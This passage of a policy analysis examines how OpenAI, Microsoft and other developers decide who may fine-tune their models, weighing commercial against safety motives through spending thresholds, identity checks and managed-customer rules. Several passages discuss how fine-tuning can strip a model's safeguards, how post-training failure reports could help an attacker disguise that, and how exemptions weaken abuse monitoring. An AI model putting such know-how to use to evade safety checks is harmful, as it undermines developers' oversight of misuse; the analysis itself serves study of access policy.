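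Abusers can also buy accounts, and the prices give some idea of how well a check keeps them out. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the price of getting a fake account past text-message verification, in which a platform sends a code to a phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The typical price is under 30 US cents, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The index covers social media and commercial platforms, so prices for AI accounts may differ.

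A fifty-dollar threshold would cost more than 150 times as much as one of these phone checks. This supports the claim that payment deters throwaway accounts, at least when an abuser needs many. But some accounts for sale have already passed stricter checks. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, from the security company DomainTools, describes shops that sell high-trust advertising accounts for up to €300, as well as social media accounts that have already passed an identity check. Buying a high-trust account may therefore cost less than earning that status honestly.

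Payment and identity records may also point to the wrong person. One of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran a shop for stolen card details. In its August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described another such shop, as well as services that create false identities. If an abuser pays with a stolen card, the payment record identifies the victim, though the developer may still notice if the same card appears on several accounts.

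### Low and high thresholds

The safety case is much stronger for a low spending threshold than for a high one. Suppose that a $50 threshold in the earlier example admits 95% of legitimate applicants and 40% of malicious ones. It would stop 60 of the 100 malicious applicants and refuse 4,995 legitimate ones. All the figures here are invented.

| Rule | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious applicants stopped | Likelihood ratio | Legitimate refusals per malicious applicant stopped |
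|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending threshold | 4,995 | 60 | 0.42 | 83 |
| High spending threshold | 79,920 | 95 | 0.25 | 841 |
| High threshold, if abusers pay as readily as others | 79,920 | 80 | 1 | 999 |
| Review of identity and purpose | 9,990 | 95 | 0.056 | 105 |

The low threshold has a worse likelihood ratio than the high one because it lets more abusers through, but it refuses far fewer legitimate customers. Moving from the low threshold to the high one stops another 35 malicious applicants but also refuses another 74,925 legitimate ones, or about 2,141 for each malicious applicant stopped. A developer would need to expect very serious harm from each of those 35 to justify the move on safety grounds.

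The high threshold might look even worse against real abusers. Those who only want free accounts would mostly give up at fifty dollars, while a government-backed group or a thief with a company's credentials would get past five thousand. In published studies, fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards has generally cost from under a dollar to a few hundred dollars. A low threshold can therefore cost more than the training itself. That may deter someone who is merely curious, but almost anyone with a serious plan could still afford the total.

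A developer that restricts fine-tuning to its largest customers would need a different safety argument, such as one based on what its account staff know about them. It could support that argument by showing that the staff ask how customers intend to use fine-tuning and sometimes refuse one who would have paid.

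## What did OpenAI's rules for fine-tuning select for?

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI decided who could fine-tune its models based on a customer's past use of an older model, payments, identity documents and, by the end, whether the customer was still using a model it had already fine-tuned. Only one of these rules required much spending, and OpenAI dropped it within a month. The complaint that OpenAI favoured some customers fits GPT-5 better, because OpenAI let dozens of customers fine-tune that model, then began closing the service without opening it to anyone else.

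### Experience with an older model

OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, eight months after self-serve fine-tuning opened for GPT-3.5. The company was more cautious with GPT-4. Its *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) describes an experimental programme for fine-tuning GPT-4, to which developers "actively using GPT-3.5 fine-tuning" would be able to apply as quality and safety improved. OpenAI didn't define active use or say what it would ask applicants.

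The criterion suited the concern about quality. Early results suggested that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning improved it much, and customers with some practice were more likely to do that work and give useful reports of problems. The criterion also had some value for safety, because OpenAI would already have handled the customer's earlier training files. But an abuser could build up the same history cheaply, since OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) to train GPT-3.5. Three passes over a 100,000-token file cost $2.40.

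Requiring past use of fine-tuning was closer to a commercial criterion than a risk criterion, because OpenAI could learn more from it about the account than about the risk of misuse. But the requirement did little to sort customers by budget, since a hobbyist who had fine-tuned a few small models could apply and a bank new to fine-tuning could not.

The prices don't suggest that OpenAI was charging the select group a high premium either. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* lists a price of $90 per million tokens for training GPT-4, so the same small job would have cost $27. Using the fine-tuned model cost 1.5 times as much as using ordinary GPT-4. Using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was open to far more customers, cost three times as much as using the ordinary version.

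### Payment thresholds

OpenAI published its usage tiers in November 2023 to show customers how their usage limits would rise automatically. In July 2024 it also used the tiers to decide who could fine-tune GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. According to the forum thread *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning*, the announcement came on 23 July and only tiers 4 and 5 had access. Other customers got an error message telling them they had to reach tier 4. Users in the thread *Error creating job* said that tier 4 required $250 in payments and at least 14 days since the first payment.

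This rule fits the middle version of the charge, that the criterion was commercial, better than any of OpenAI's other fine-tuning rules. But OpenAI didn't present it as a safety measure. In its announcement, as a user quoted it in *Fine Tuning for GPT4o Mini on Lower Tiers*, OpenAI gave no reason for the restriction and said only that it planned "to gradually expand access to all tiers".

The threshold was high compared with the price of the service. A user in *Error creating job* worked out that three passes over a 100,000-token file would cost about 90 cents. A customer who wanted to train one small model had to have spent nearly 280 times that amount, though the money also bought ordinary use. The threshold might have put off a student, but it probably wouldn't have stopped a company, and a serious abuser could have paid it and waited two weeks.

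OpenAI was also giving away two million training tokens a day until 23 September, worth about $6 at the same rate. An offer like that attracts throwaway accounts, so OpenAI may have restricted access by tier to limit the cost of the giveaway. The restriction may also have reduced the load on OpenAI's computers in the first weeks. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the fact that the restriction lasted less than a month.

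OpenAI had removed the restriction by 20 August, when *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that customers on all paid usage tiers could fine-tune both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Until 23 September, OpenAI also gave every organisation a million free GPT-4o training tokens a day, which normally cost $25. Free trials are a common way to win paying customers, so the offer wasn't necessarily generous, but it would be odd for a company trying to push small customers out to let them train one of its best models for free.

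OpenAI had given a few customers access to GPT-4o fine-tuning a couple of months earlier. It called them "a handful of trusted partners" and said it had worked with them to test the feature and learn how they would use it, but it didn't explain what made them trusted.

The partners benefited from their head start. Cosine used it to build the programming assistant behind the record SWE-bench score mentioned earlier. On the full version of that test, the assistant scored 30.08%, up from its own previous best of 19.27%. Another partner, Distyl, ranked first on a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries. Competitors could not fine-tune the same model until August.

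### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use some of its future models. OpenAI said the aim was "to mitigate unsafe use of AI", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Someone at the organisation had to submit a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI set no spending threshold for verification.

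That year OpenAI also began requiring the check for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, the model produces several answers to each question, a grader defined by the customer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had announced an early trial of the method in December 2024. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* later announced that verified organisations could use it on the reasoning model o4-mini. It also reported that Accordance, a trial member, had improved a model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%.

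On the same day, OpenAI opened ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, its fastest and cheapest model. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that every paid tier could use it. So the reasoning model had the stricter rule, which also required proof of identity. A company sorting customers by budget would more likely have required a higher usage tier. The identity requirement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI restricted access based on risk than anything in its 2023 and 2024 rules.

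OpenAI had introduced verification for access to models generally, so the verification rule may not reflect any particular worry about fine-tuning. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, suggested that verification might also be meant to prevent theft of intellectual property.

The check was also easy to pass. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes being accepted at once after uploading pictures of an ID and a face. The post says it is unclear whether reinforcement fine-tuning also required some usage tier, but notes that $1,000 of spending was enough for the highest one. Training cost $100 an hour, so ten hours of it would have reached that amount. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that verification was a "baby step" and that relying on it alone would create a false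 sense of security.

OpenAI halved the price of reinforcement fine-tuning for customers who shared their datasets, which it said could help improve future models. The price did not depend on the customer's size. The discount would appeal least to a bank or law firm with confidential records, which might also be best able to pay full price. In that respect, the discount resembles versioning. But it may simply have reflected what the data was worth to OpenAI.

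Verification has since become more demanding. Under the late-2026 version of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation. A business may have to give its registration or tax number and describe its activities or intended use, and OpenAI may screen it for risk. These questions are much more relevant to misuse risk than payment history is. They could also be harder for an informal research group to answer than for even a small registered company.

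OpenAI also uses business verification for advertisers, so not every use of it concerns dangerous models. Passing doesn't guarantee access, since some features also require a separate review or "sufficient usage or budget limits", which is again a commercial criterion. Rejected applicants can't get additional details about the decision, so it's hard for outsiders to tell which criterion led to the rejection.

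### Large contracts

In November 2023, alongside the experimental programme for GPT-4, OpenAI announced a much more exclusive service called Custom Models. OpenAI's researchers would work with selected organisations and could change every step of a model's training. Organisations could apply to the programme, which OpenAI called "very limited (and expensive)". OpenAI meant it mainly for customers with at least billions of tokens of their own data.

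OpenAI mentioned safety when it explained the limits on GPT-4 fine-tuning, but not those on Custom Models, although that programme allowed far deeper changes to a model. A reasonable explanation is that OpenAI's own staff would do the training, so a customer would have to get a harmful project past them. The staff would also have to spend a great deal of time on each customer, which is enough to explain both the price and the small number of places.

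In April 2024 OpenAI added a less extensive version called assisted fine-tuning. OpenAI had already spent several weeks working with SK Telecom, a Korean operator with more than 30 million subscribers, to improve GPT-4's handling of customer service conversations in Korean. For Harvey, which makes an AI tool for lawyers, OpenAI went further and trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers who compared its answers with GPT-4's preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Both projects required specialist work that a customer couldn't have ordered through the self-serve page.

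Later contracts were larger. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million per client, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*. For this fee, OpenAI's engineers adapted models such as GPT-4o to the client's data and built applications, including chatbots, around them. Clients included the US Department of Defense and Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company.

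Only giant customers could get this level of service. But any paying customer could already fine-tune GPT-4o, and didn't need one of these contracts to do so while self-serve fine-tuning remained open. At the self-serve price of $25 per million tokens, $10 million would have paid for training on 400 billion tokens, so the clients were presumably paying mostly for engineers and software. The minimum price alone isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI charged them more than its costs justified.

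### Safety checks on every customer

Many of the safeguards did not depend on a customer's tier. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, an automated system screens the training file when a customer starts a job, and OpenAI screens the test file as well. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, such as sexual content involving minors and instructions for crime or self-harm. Each category has its own pass mark, and if too many answers in any category fail, the customer can't deploy the model.

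OpenAI said in 2024 that it continually ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and monitored how customers used them. It described these checks, not the payment requirement, as its protection against misuse. The checks are easier to justify on safety grounds than a usage tier, because they examine what the customer has trained and how the customer uses the model. OpenAI's published guide doesn't exempt customers who spend more from these checks.

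The checks burdened honest customers. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a job, about the smallest possible, that took two hours but should have taken 20 minutes without the slow stages at the start and end, including data validation and a final policy evaluation. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer insisted that a rejected file was clean and complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what triggered the rejection. Another objected that the system could block a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. These complaints aren't about spending. OpenAI may have had good reason to reject some of the files, but nobody outside the company can check.

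The checks were also not enough to stop a determined attacker, as the attacks described earlier showed. When a model fails the final test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were responsible and suggests using that information for retraining. This helps someone who weakened the safeguards by accident, but also someone who did so deliberately and wants to know what to disguise. The categories are fairly broad, and none deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the category for illicit acts would have to cover both.

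A developer could sensibly have vetted customers to cover some of these weaknesses. OpenAI's identity check might have helped a little by making it harder for banned customers to return. The $250 threshold would have done less, and OpenAI removed it without announcing a replacement check. Safety therefore seems to have rested mainly on the checks that applied to everyone.

### GPT-5 and the case for testing with a few customers

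Only a small group of customers fine-tuned GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit*, published in October 2025, said that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private beta and that the company was working with "dozens of customers" to refine it before wider release. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lists the model as in private preview on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it chose the participants.

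The wider release never reached OpenAI's self-serve customers. In June 2026, OpenAI still listed nothing newer for fine-tuning than the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini. By then, Sawers reported, the company had confirmed it wouldn't add models or features while it wound the service down. There is no public sign that it let customers fine-tune any model after GPT-5, though a private arrangement could easily have gone unnoticed.

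One reply to critics is that companies routinely test new products with a few customers. Early versions have faults, which are easier to fix with forty customers than with forty thousand. A fault in fine-tuning might also weaken a model's safeguards, so starting small has a safety benefit even if every tester is honest. OpenAI's record supports much of this reply.

| Model | Who had access at first | What happened next |
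|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Active GPT-3.5 fine-tuners, by application, from November 2023 | OpenAI steered customers to GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | A handful of partners, for a couple of months | All paid tiers, August 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | Usage tiers 4 and 5, July 2024 | All paid tiers, by 20 August 2024 |
| o4-mini | Alpha programme, announced December 2024 | Verified organisations, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Dozens of customers, October 2025 | No wider release before the service began to close |

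In three of the five cases, OpenAI widened access within months. A company using trials to disguise permanent market segmentation would have taken longer to end them. GPT-4 is a special case because OpenAI soon had a cheaper, faster model and told customers to use that instead. With GPT-5, the closure began seven months after OpenAI announced the private beta.

But the reply explains only why the group was small, not why one company got a place and another didn't. If OpenAI picked customers whose staff its own employees already knew, the selection would have been at least partly commercial, even though the test was genuine. The chosen customers also got an advantage over their competitors. For GPT-5, that advantage didn't last long, because OpenAI scheduled the model to shut down on 11 December 2026, and its policy is to retire fine-tuned versions at the same time.

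### The closure

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages and has published the exact rule for each. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model to generate answers in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from anyone.

Spending plays no part in these rules. A bank that was paying OpenAI a million dollars a year in May but had never fine-tuned a model would have lost access to fine-tuning immediately. A hobbyist who had trained GPT-4o mini for 90 cents could have stayed until January as long as he kept using the result, and a single request would satisfy the published wording. The July deadline came only 56 days after the announcement, so a customer who hadn't used his model for a year could still have qualified by sending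 that request on the day he heard the news.

The rules didn't select for low misuse risk either. Someone who had stripped a model's safeguards and was using it every day would have met the July requirement unless OpenAI had caught them, while a hospital that had never tried fine-tuning would not have. The requirement tested only whether a customer still relied on a fine-tuned model, which is what a company would want to know if it was retiring a product and wanted to limit disruption for existing users.

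OpenAI gave active customers eight months' notice, which suggests that it saw no emergency. Its policy on retiring models allows a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one. That policy doesn't cover features such as fine-tuning, but the company would presumably have moved faster if it had thought the service too dangerous to continue. Microsoft has continued to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

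In its email to developers, OpenAI explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 and cheaper prompting had reduced the need for fine-tuning. This was quite a change from April 2024, when the company predicted that "the vast majority of organizations" would eventually develop customised models. Sawers quotes others in the industry who agree with the newer view. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for improving AI agents without retraining them, so his choice of experts may favour that view.

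A critic could answer that OpenAI had itself reduced demand for fine-tuning. It had only ever let most customers fine-tune older models. By 2026, they had to choose between a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and an ordinary GPT-5.5, and many would have preferred the newer model even if fine-tuning was still useful. The fall in use therefore doesn't show how many customers would have paid to fine-tune GPT-5.5. This is a good objection to OpenAI's account of demand, but it doesn't show that the company had a hidden motive.

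Safety may have played some part in the decision not to offer fine-tuning for newer models. A more capable model could do more harm without its safeguards, and testing every customised version might cost more. But OpenAI didn't cite safety. If it habitually used safety to disguise commercial decisions, it could easily have done so here, and critics could hardly have disproved the claim. The email is modest evidence against the strong version of the charge, at least for fine-tuning.

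Weak demand is the best fit among the commercial explanations, since OpenAI turned away newcomers of every size and let existing users finish. A shortage of computing capacity may have contributed. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guessed that OpenAI had set fine-tuning aside until its new data centres had power to spare. But OpenAI has announced no plan to bring the service back, and it would have started by removing idle fine-tuned models if they were taking up valuable hardware, which it didn't do.

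Existing customers get less use out of the extra months than the dates suggest, because the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models shut down on 14 January. A customer who trains one of them on the last permitted day can use the result for eight days.

### What large customers can still buy

Price discrimination would look more plausible if OpenAI had withdrawn the cheap service and kept selling an expensive one to large customers. Such an option exists for running old models. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. This probably favours customers with large budgets, since reserving computers for one customer is expensive. But OpenAI doesn't mention further training as part of this offer.

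The other candidate is the OpenAI Deployment Company, a subsidiary that OpenAI launched in 2026 with more than $4 billion in investment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* describes engineers who work at a client's offices, identify useful tasks and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and software. The engineers are supposed to get early access to new models, which could give their clients an advantage over companies that can't afford their help. More than 2,000 companies owned by the subsidiary's investment partners are potential customers.

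None of the announced work involves training a model's weights. The Decoder speculates that OpenAI could earn more from each customer through "potential fine-tuned enterprise variants." The older $10 million contracts did include adapting models, but it isn't public whether OpenAI still accepts such work or would do it with its current models. If it does, the closure would look more like the earlier bank example, in which the developer gave up a cheap service to charge more for the managed one.

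## What do the rules at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic select for?

Microsoft's rules fit the middle version of the charge better than OpenAI's do. Depending on the service, a customer may need an account team, an invitation or thousands of software licences, regardless of what the model is for. But the rule that Microsoft ties most clearly to safety governs who may weaken the safeguards around a model, not who may fine-tune one.

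### Who may switch off Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through Foundry, the AI platform on its Azure cloud. It applies two safeguards to them. Content filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, check each request and answer in real time and block harmful material. Abuse monitoring looks for repeated content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the rules.

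Microsoft lets any customer adjust how strict the filters are. But customers need approval under Limited Access, its policy for sensitive services, to turn the filters off, even partially, or to change the abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers only customers who have an account team or belong to an eligible programme. They must also meet further requirements, which may be stricter for some advanced models.

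In 2024, Microsoft also restricted access to the models themselves, approving only enterprise customers and partners. Most models are now open without registration to any Azure customer who accepts the standard safeguards, but customers who want fewer safeguards must still pass the account test. This makes sense if Microsoft is worried about misuse, although opening the models also gave it more customers.

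The other services under the policy suggest the same worry. In a 2025 version of its FAQ, Microsoft applied Limited Access to features for imitating voices, recognising speakers, identifying faces and spotting celebrities, while other features of the same products needed no registration. The restricted features would be useful for impersonating or tracking somebody, so Microsoft seems to have chosen them by how dangerous they were, even though it selected customers by whether they had an account team.

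According to the FAQ, Microsoft can't accept requests to become a managed customer. Customers who aren't managed may still submit the form, and Microsoft promises to contact them about any chance to join an eligible programme. The FAQ doesn't give a spending threshold, so it's unclear how large a customer has to be to qualify as managed.

Microsoft also gives managed commercial customers priority in two data-centre regions, in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. This looks more like a way to share out limited capacity than a way to prevent misuse.

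Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described how the rule affected a startup that has to process sensitive data. The startup had already made the filters as lenient as it could, but they still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, so it applied to have them modified. On 3 May, Bell reported that Microsoft had refused, giving the reason "Unmanaged" and saying it could not accept applications for managed status. Bell called this a serious blocker for a company that had been building its product for a year.

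This is one user's account and apparently unverified, but its statement about managed status closely matches Microsoft's FAQ, which makes it more believable. Hussein reported the same one-word reason in 2025. The reason is an optional field on Microsoft's form, so Microsoft may have had others that it didn't enter. The startup couldn't learn from the reply whether its purpose or its security would have been acceptable.

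### How Microsoft watches approved customers less

Microsoft normally uses software to look for signs of abuse. If the software finds any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's requests and answers for review, usually by another AI model. Microsoft's staff can also read material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

If Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it stops storing that customer's prompts and answers for its staff to review. Automated review may continue. If it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

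The difference matters because automated review makes mistakes. Microsoft warns in its guide to abuse monitoring that detection may be less accurate without human review, but it doesn't say by how much.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 ordinary customers are abusers, and that full monitoring catches 8 of them and misses 2. Modified monitoring that catches only half of abusers would also miss 2 if 4 in every 10,000 managed customers were abusers. Managed customers would therefore have to be 60% less likely to misuse the service to make up for the weaker monitoring. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that lets some customers off human review needs good evidence that they are safer. Microsoft hasn't published misuse rates for managed and unmanaged customers.

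Stolen credentials make the exemption riskier, because Microsoft turns off the storage for a whole Azure subscription, the account under which a customer runs its services. Someone who broke into that subscription could probably use the models without human review too, even if the real customer was trustworthy.

Microsoft filters requests to fine-tuned models just as it filters requests to ordinary ones. Because Microsoft modifies monitoring for the whole subscription, the exemption probably covers fine-tuned models that the customer runs under that subscription, but Microsoft doesn't say so outright.

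If it does, a managed customer with both permissions could run a model whose training had weakened its refusals, with no filter on the answers and no human review. The remaining safeguard would be Microsoft's own testing, which checks each fine-tuned model for harmful responses and records whether the customer may deploy it. Microsoft's description of this test mentions no exemption for managed customers.

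### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft allows modified monitoring mainly to protect confidential data. Some customers handle data that they don't want Microsoft's staff to read, or have no right to share. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) raised this concern for lawyers who work with electronic evidence. At the time, Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Reviewers could see only what the system had flagged, but a law firm might reasonably object to even this limited review.

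Confidentiality gives customers a reason to want the exemption, but it doesn't explain why only managed customers can have it. A three-person law firm may have data just as confidential as a bank's. If it can't get an account team, it must accept possible human review, find another provider or do without.

Microsoft once gave a second reason, more closely related to misuse. A 2024 version of its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* described suitable customers as those with sensitive data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low". This criterion addresses risk, but it depends on how the customer uses the model, and a small customer could meet it. By May 2026, the page no longer included this wording. Microsoft may have dropped the condition or moved it to the application process.

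Managed status isn't enough by itself. In 2024, Microsoft also restricted which uses qualified, and its current rules mention "additional requirements" without listing them. These checks may be careful and may stop some managed customers, but unmanaged customers are ruled out before the checks apply.

The earlier safety case for managed status still has some force here, since nobody at Microsoft will read the customer's suspicious requests. It would be stronger if small customers could provide the same assurance another way, such as through an outside audit. The eligible programmes might offer this, but Microsoft's Limited Access rules don't name them.

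### Fine-tuning OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft doesn't appear to require managed status for ordinary fine-tuning, and for several years it has tried to attract more customers to the service. In *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*, the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2025) announced in May 2025 that fine-tuning was coming to a dozen more regions at lower prices. He named the cost of experimentation as one of the two main obstacles for customers. Microsoft would be unlikely to make experimentation cheaper if it wanted to keep small customers out.

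Access then began to depend on when a customer had started. In February 2026, davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September. Anyone else had until 31 March to become a customer. He expected that from April Microsoft would be the only company offering to fine-tune them, and he invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Microsoft.

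The announcement reads like a sales pitch and doesn't discuss safety. Davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions of these models, an average of billions each. Microsoft had an obvious reason to keep such customers. But the rule didn't depend on usage, and a new customer of any size could join before the deadline.

Microsoft later extended the dates and applied the same approach to other models. Under its June 2026 schedule, new customers could start training a model until Microsoft retired the ordinary version, while existing customers had at least six more months.

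| Model | Training ends for newcomers | Training ends for existing customers, at the earliest | Fine-tuned versions shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

If Microsoft kept to this schedule, new customers have been unable to fine-tune any of these models since mid-October. This is much like OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning, except that existing customers keep access for longer.

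Microsoft defines an existing customer of an ordinary model it is phasing out as an Azure subscription that has ever deployed that version. A new subscription doesn't qualify, even if the same organisation has another that does. Microsoft may define the term differently for fine-tuning, which follows a separate schedule. If it uses the same definition, a hobbyist who deployed the model once would qualify, but a new department of a large company might not. Like OpenAI's closure rules, this test wouldn't select for low misuse risk.

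### GPT-5 by invitation

Microsoft treats GPT-5 differently. In a May 2026 update, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of the model out of preview but still required approval (Microsoft, 2026). It promised approved customers stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, which is a commitment about how reliably the service will run. These benefits help businesses that depend on a fine-tuned model but do not protect against misuse.

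Microsoft's guide to the technique describes access as "by invitation only" and tells customers to contact their account team, but the update lets newcomers request access through the model catalogue. Microsoft doesn't explain in either how it decides, so an unmanaged customer can't tell whether applying is worthwhile.

The guide lists no such restriction for o4-mini, which customers train by the same method, so the method alone can't explain the restriction on GPT-5. Microsoft hasn't given a reason. It might be worried about a more capable model, be short of computing capacity or want to reserve GPT-5 for its best customers.

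Microsoft doesn't list a minimum payment for either model. It automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when the cost reaches $5,000, and the customer has to choose to continue. This protects customers from unexpectedly large bills, and would be odd if Microsoft selected customers by how much they spent on training. Microsoft could still select them by what they spend elsewhere.

### The 5,000-licence rule

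Microsoft's clearest commercial criterion applies to Copilot Tuning. This service adapts Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, to an organisation's own documents. Microsoft offers templates for tasks such as drafting, summarising and checking documents. Customers can change the instructions and tools, but they can also train the underlying model through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, so the service includes fine-tuning in the sense used here.

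When it introduced the service, Microsoft admitted organisations with more than 5,000 Copilot seats to an early-access programme. It then screened them for whether their plans suited the three tasks then available. In a guide from early 2026, Microsoft set the minimum for a public preview at 5,000 licences. If a licence cost $30 a month, 5,000 would cost $1.8 million a year.

Tuning was on by default for every licensed employee at an organisation with 5,000 licences, but an organisation with 4,999 couldn't see the settings. Since thousands of employees could train models as soon as their organisation qualified, Microsoft wasn't using the threshold to identify a few trusted people.

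The customer's administrator could restrict tuning to certain employees and ask others for a business justification. This is the closest the guide comes to a review of purpose, but it's optional and Microsoft doesn't carry it out. It would help a company control its staff without helping Microsoft identify a dangerous company.

This doesn't mean Microsoft was dishonest, because it didn't describe the threshold as a safety measure. A tool for summarising office documents also probably carries less risk than unrestricted fine-tuning. Starting with large organisations had practical advantages, since they have many documents to train on and many employees to test the results. Microsoft also said it might help early customers set the service up, so its support costs could have been high.

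The rule may also have been temporary. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a notice from Microsoft, describes a plan to pause tuning from 20 August 2026 and move it to another product, Copilot Studio. A new preview was due in September and a general release in December. The notice doesn't include a licence minimum. If the general release has none, the threshold will look more like a way to limit a trial. If Microsoft keeps the threshold once the service is mature and cheap to support, segmentation becomes a more likely explanation.

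### Tuning with Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft's newest tuning services start with customers who work directly with its staff. *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a form of reinforcement learning based on a company's data and working methods. During the private preview, Microsoft's engineers help the customer choose a task, decide how to measure success, run the training and deliver the finished system.

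The first customers included the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and the consultancies McKinsey and EY. EY planned to give its tuned system to 75,000 tax professionals. The Josh Bersin Company, a much smaller human resources specialist, was also included, so a company didn't have to be large to take part. The dairy company Land O'Lakes had already appeared in Microsoft's launch announcement for Copilot Tuning, which suggests Microsoft chose at least some of the participants from customers it already knew.

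The engineers would have a good chance to notice a harmful project, as OpenAI's staff did under its custom contracts. Microsoft doesn't mention this as a reason for involving them, but emphasises that data stays within the customer's own controls and that the results are better. In Microsoft's human resources department, for example, the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13% to 87%.

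In November, Microsoft offered to license the weights of its own MAI models. Customers may run the licensed models only on Azure, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). This restriction is consistent with either a commercial or a safety motive, because it keeps customers paying for Microsoft's cloud and also makes it harder for the weights to leak to someone who would misuse them.

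In *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, Microsoft initially limits the licences to what it calls Frontier Company engagements and tells everyone else to contact their account team. The document gives no price or eligibility rule. A startup without an account team has no obvious way to get a licence.

Companies without access could be at a disadvantage if the early results are typical. AT&T reports that its tuned version of one MAI model is better than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network, and 50 times cheaper. Optimizely, which makes software for testing websites, raised a model's score on its chosen test from 66.1 to 83.6 by fine-tuning it. These are customers' own results on a sales page, so they are probably among the best. But they suggest that fine-tuning is still valuable for narrow tasks, although OpenAI says newer models have reduced the need for it.

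Microsoft's product range has begun to resemble the earlier bank example. New customers are losing self-serve fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, while large customers can buy tuning that comes with engineers. However, Microsoft has said that Frontier Tuning will come to Copilot Studio and Foundry, where customers could use it themselves. It also sells open-weight models that anyone can train elsewhere. A developer trying to force customers into an expensive managed service would have reason to avoid both of these steps.

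### Claude, Nova and Gemini

Anthropic's models are harder to assess because customers may fine-tune them through another company. The "enterprise customers" in Sawers's report on Claude and Gemini could be companies with negotiated contracts or businesses that use Amazon's and Google's clouds. Requiring a negotiated contract would be a commercial criterion, while accepting any business that uses those clouds might exclude almost nobody.

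Microsoft's June 2026 schedule also lists eight Claude models on Foundry, including the restricted Mythos Preview, but no fine-tuned versions. This is only weak evidence that Foundry customers can't fine-tune Claude, because the schedule's list of fine-tuned models covers models Microsoft sells itself, and Anthropic sells Claude there as a partner.

When a developer sells fine-tuning through a cloud company, either company could be responsible for a refusal. For instance, Anthropic might decide which Claude models customers can train, while Amazon decides which accounts qualify. A refusal based on account status would then be evidence about Amazon's criteria, but not necessarily about Anthropic's. Amazon could also apply different rules to Nova, its own family of models.

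In the table below, "unpublished" means that Microsoft's guides and announcements don't mention the point. "Not researched" marks terms at Amazon and Google that may well be public.

| Service | Commercial criterion | Risk criterion | Minimum payment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
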